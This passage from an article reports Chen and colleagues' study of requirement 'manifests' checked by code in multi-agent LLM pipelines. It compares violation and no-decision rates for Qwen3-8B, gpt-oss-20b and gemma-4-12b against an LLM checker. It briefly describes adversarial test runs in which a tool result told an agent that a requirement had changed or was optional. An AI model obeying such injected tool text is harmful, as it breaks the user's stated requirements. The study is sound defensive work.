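5. A program tests the decision against every condition. If one fails, the merging agent gets a single chance to repair the decision. If it fails again, the system makes no decision.

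The program can also sign the manifest so that a receiver can detect any later change to it. The signature does not show whether the manifest was correct when it was signed.

For the revenue question, the manifest could pair the user's words "only audited figures" with the condition that every figure has the audit status "true". The writing agent and the final check would then both have the requirement, even if the planner left it out of the retrieval agent's instruction. In case B, the check would stop an answer based on the unaudited figure if audit status were a required field.

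### Code compared with an LLM checker

Chen and colleagues gave a program and an LLM checker the same manifest and ran both on the same decisions by the small model Qwen3-8B. The comparison covered 61 decisions that broke at least one requirement, all from runs in which an agent had read in a tool result that a requirement had changed or was optional. The program caught 78.7% of them and the LLM checker caught 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from other runs, the program's false alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower than the LLM checker's.

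The LLM checker was Qwen3-8B itself, so a stronger model might do better. The other two models in the main study made too few violating decisions for a useful comparison.

The next table shows the results without an adversary. "Structured message" means that the orchestrator listed the requirements in JSON but included no conditions that a program could test. The manifests in the table were signed.

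| Model | Handoff and check | Met every requirement | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Structured message, no check | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Structured message, LLM checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Manifest, checked by code | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Structured message, no check | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Structured message, LLM checker | 100% | 0% | 0% |
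| gpt-oss-20b | Manifest, checked by code | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Structured message, no check | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Structured message, LLM checker | 91.7% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| gemma-4-12b | Manifest, checked by code | 77.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |

For Qwen3-8B, the manifest cut violations from 56.2% to 14.6%, but the system made no more correct decisions. It mostly declined to decide cases it would otherwise have gotten wrong. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a person can take over the unresolved cases, as with making a payment or granting access.

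The two better models did worse with the manifest. With gpt-oss-20b, the share of decisions that met every requirement fell from 97.2% to 63.9%. In 8 of 36 tasks, the orchestrator produced no usable manifest, three times because the program couldn't read its output format. Violations rose by only three tasks for each model, which could be due to chance, but Chen and colleagues explain how the manifest could cause such a rise. The program enforces any wrong condition in the manifest, and the repair can then turn a right decision into a wrong one.

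The study didn't include the largest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. In a small test of 12 tasks, the low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna broke no requirements with a structured message and one with a manifest. For models that rarely drop requirements in short messages, a manifest may be worth adding mainly as protection against tampering. Each task had only three settings and two requirements, so the results don't show how well these models would keep track of a long list.

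### Errors in extracting the requirements

To find where the remaining violations came from, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a perfect manifest. Violations fell to zero by design, because the program then enforces exactly the right conditions and blocks everything else. As with a solver, the guarantee covers only the conditions that someone has translated correctly. The rise in right decisions from 43.8% to 60.4% is more informative, because it shows that errors in the manifest had also been blocking good work.

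Qwen3-8B's most common error was to treat a preference as a requirement. Of the 139 items left after filtering, 54 were preferences, such as a statement that the team "prefers" a certain setting. The filter kept them because their quotes were genuine. The other two models more often missed a requirement or wrote a condition that was partly wrong.

The same can happen in case A if an orchestrator quotes "fiscal 2025" correctly but pairs it with the condition that the year ends on 31 December. The quote passes the filter, and the program then rejects the right figures.

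The team also designed a program that checks the manifest before work begins. It accepts an item as mandatory only if its sentence contains a word such as "must" or "required", and it stops if the manifest leaves out a sentence with such a word. They applied it to the recorded runs that had no adversary.

| Model | Requests refused | Broke a requirement, before → after | Met every requirement, before → after |
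|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 14.6% → 0% | 43.8% → 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 11.1% → 2.8% | 63.9% → 61.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 22.2% | 16.7% → 0% | 77.8% → 77.8% |

Of the 22 requests refused with Qwen3-8B, 18 refusals did no harm, because seven of those requests would have led to a violation and eleven would have produced no decision anyway. The other four would have led to a right decision. These figures are a best case, because the requests all came from one generator with fixed sentence patterns. The program looks for certain words, and a user might state a requirement without them, for example by writing "the auditors will be reading this" instead of "I can only use audited figures".

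Such a program also can't check whether a condition has the right meaning. For that, Chen and colleagues suggest extracting the conditions a second time and having a program compare the two sets item by item, or asking the user to confirm the conditions when the stakes are high. A second extraction may repeat a common misreading. Asking the user to confirm works like restating the task before the work starts, with the manifest's conditions as the restatement.
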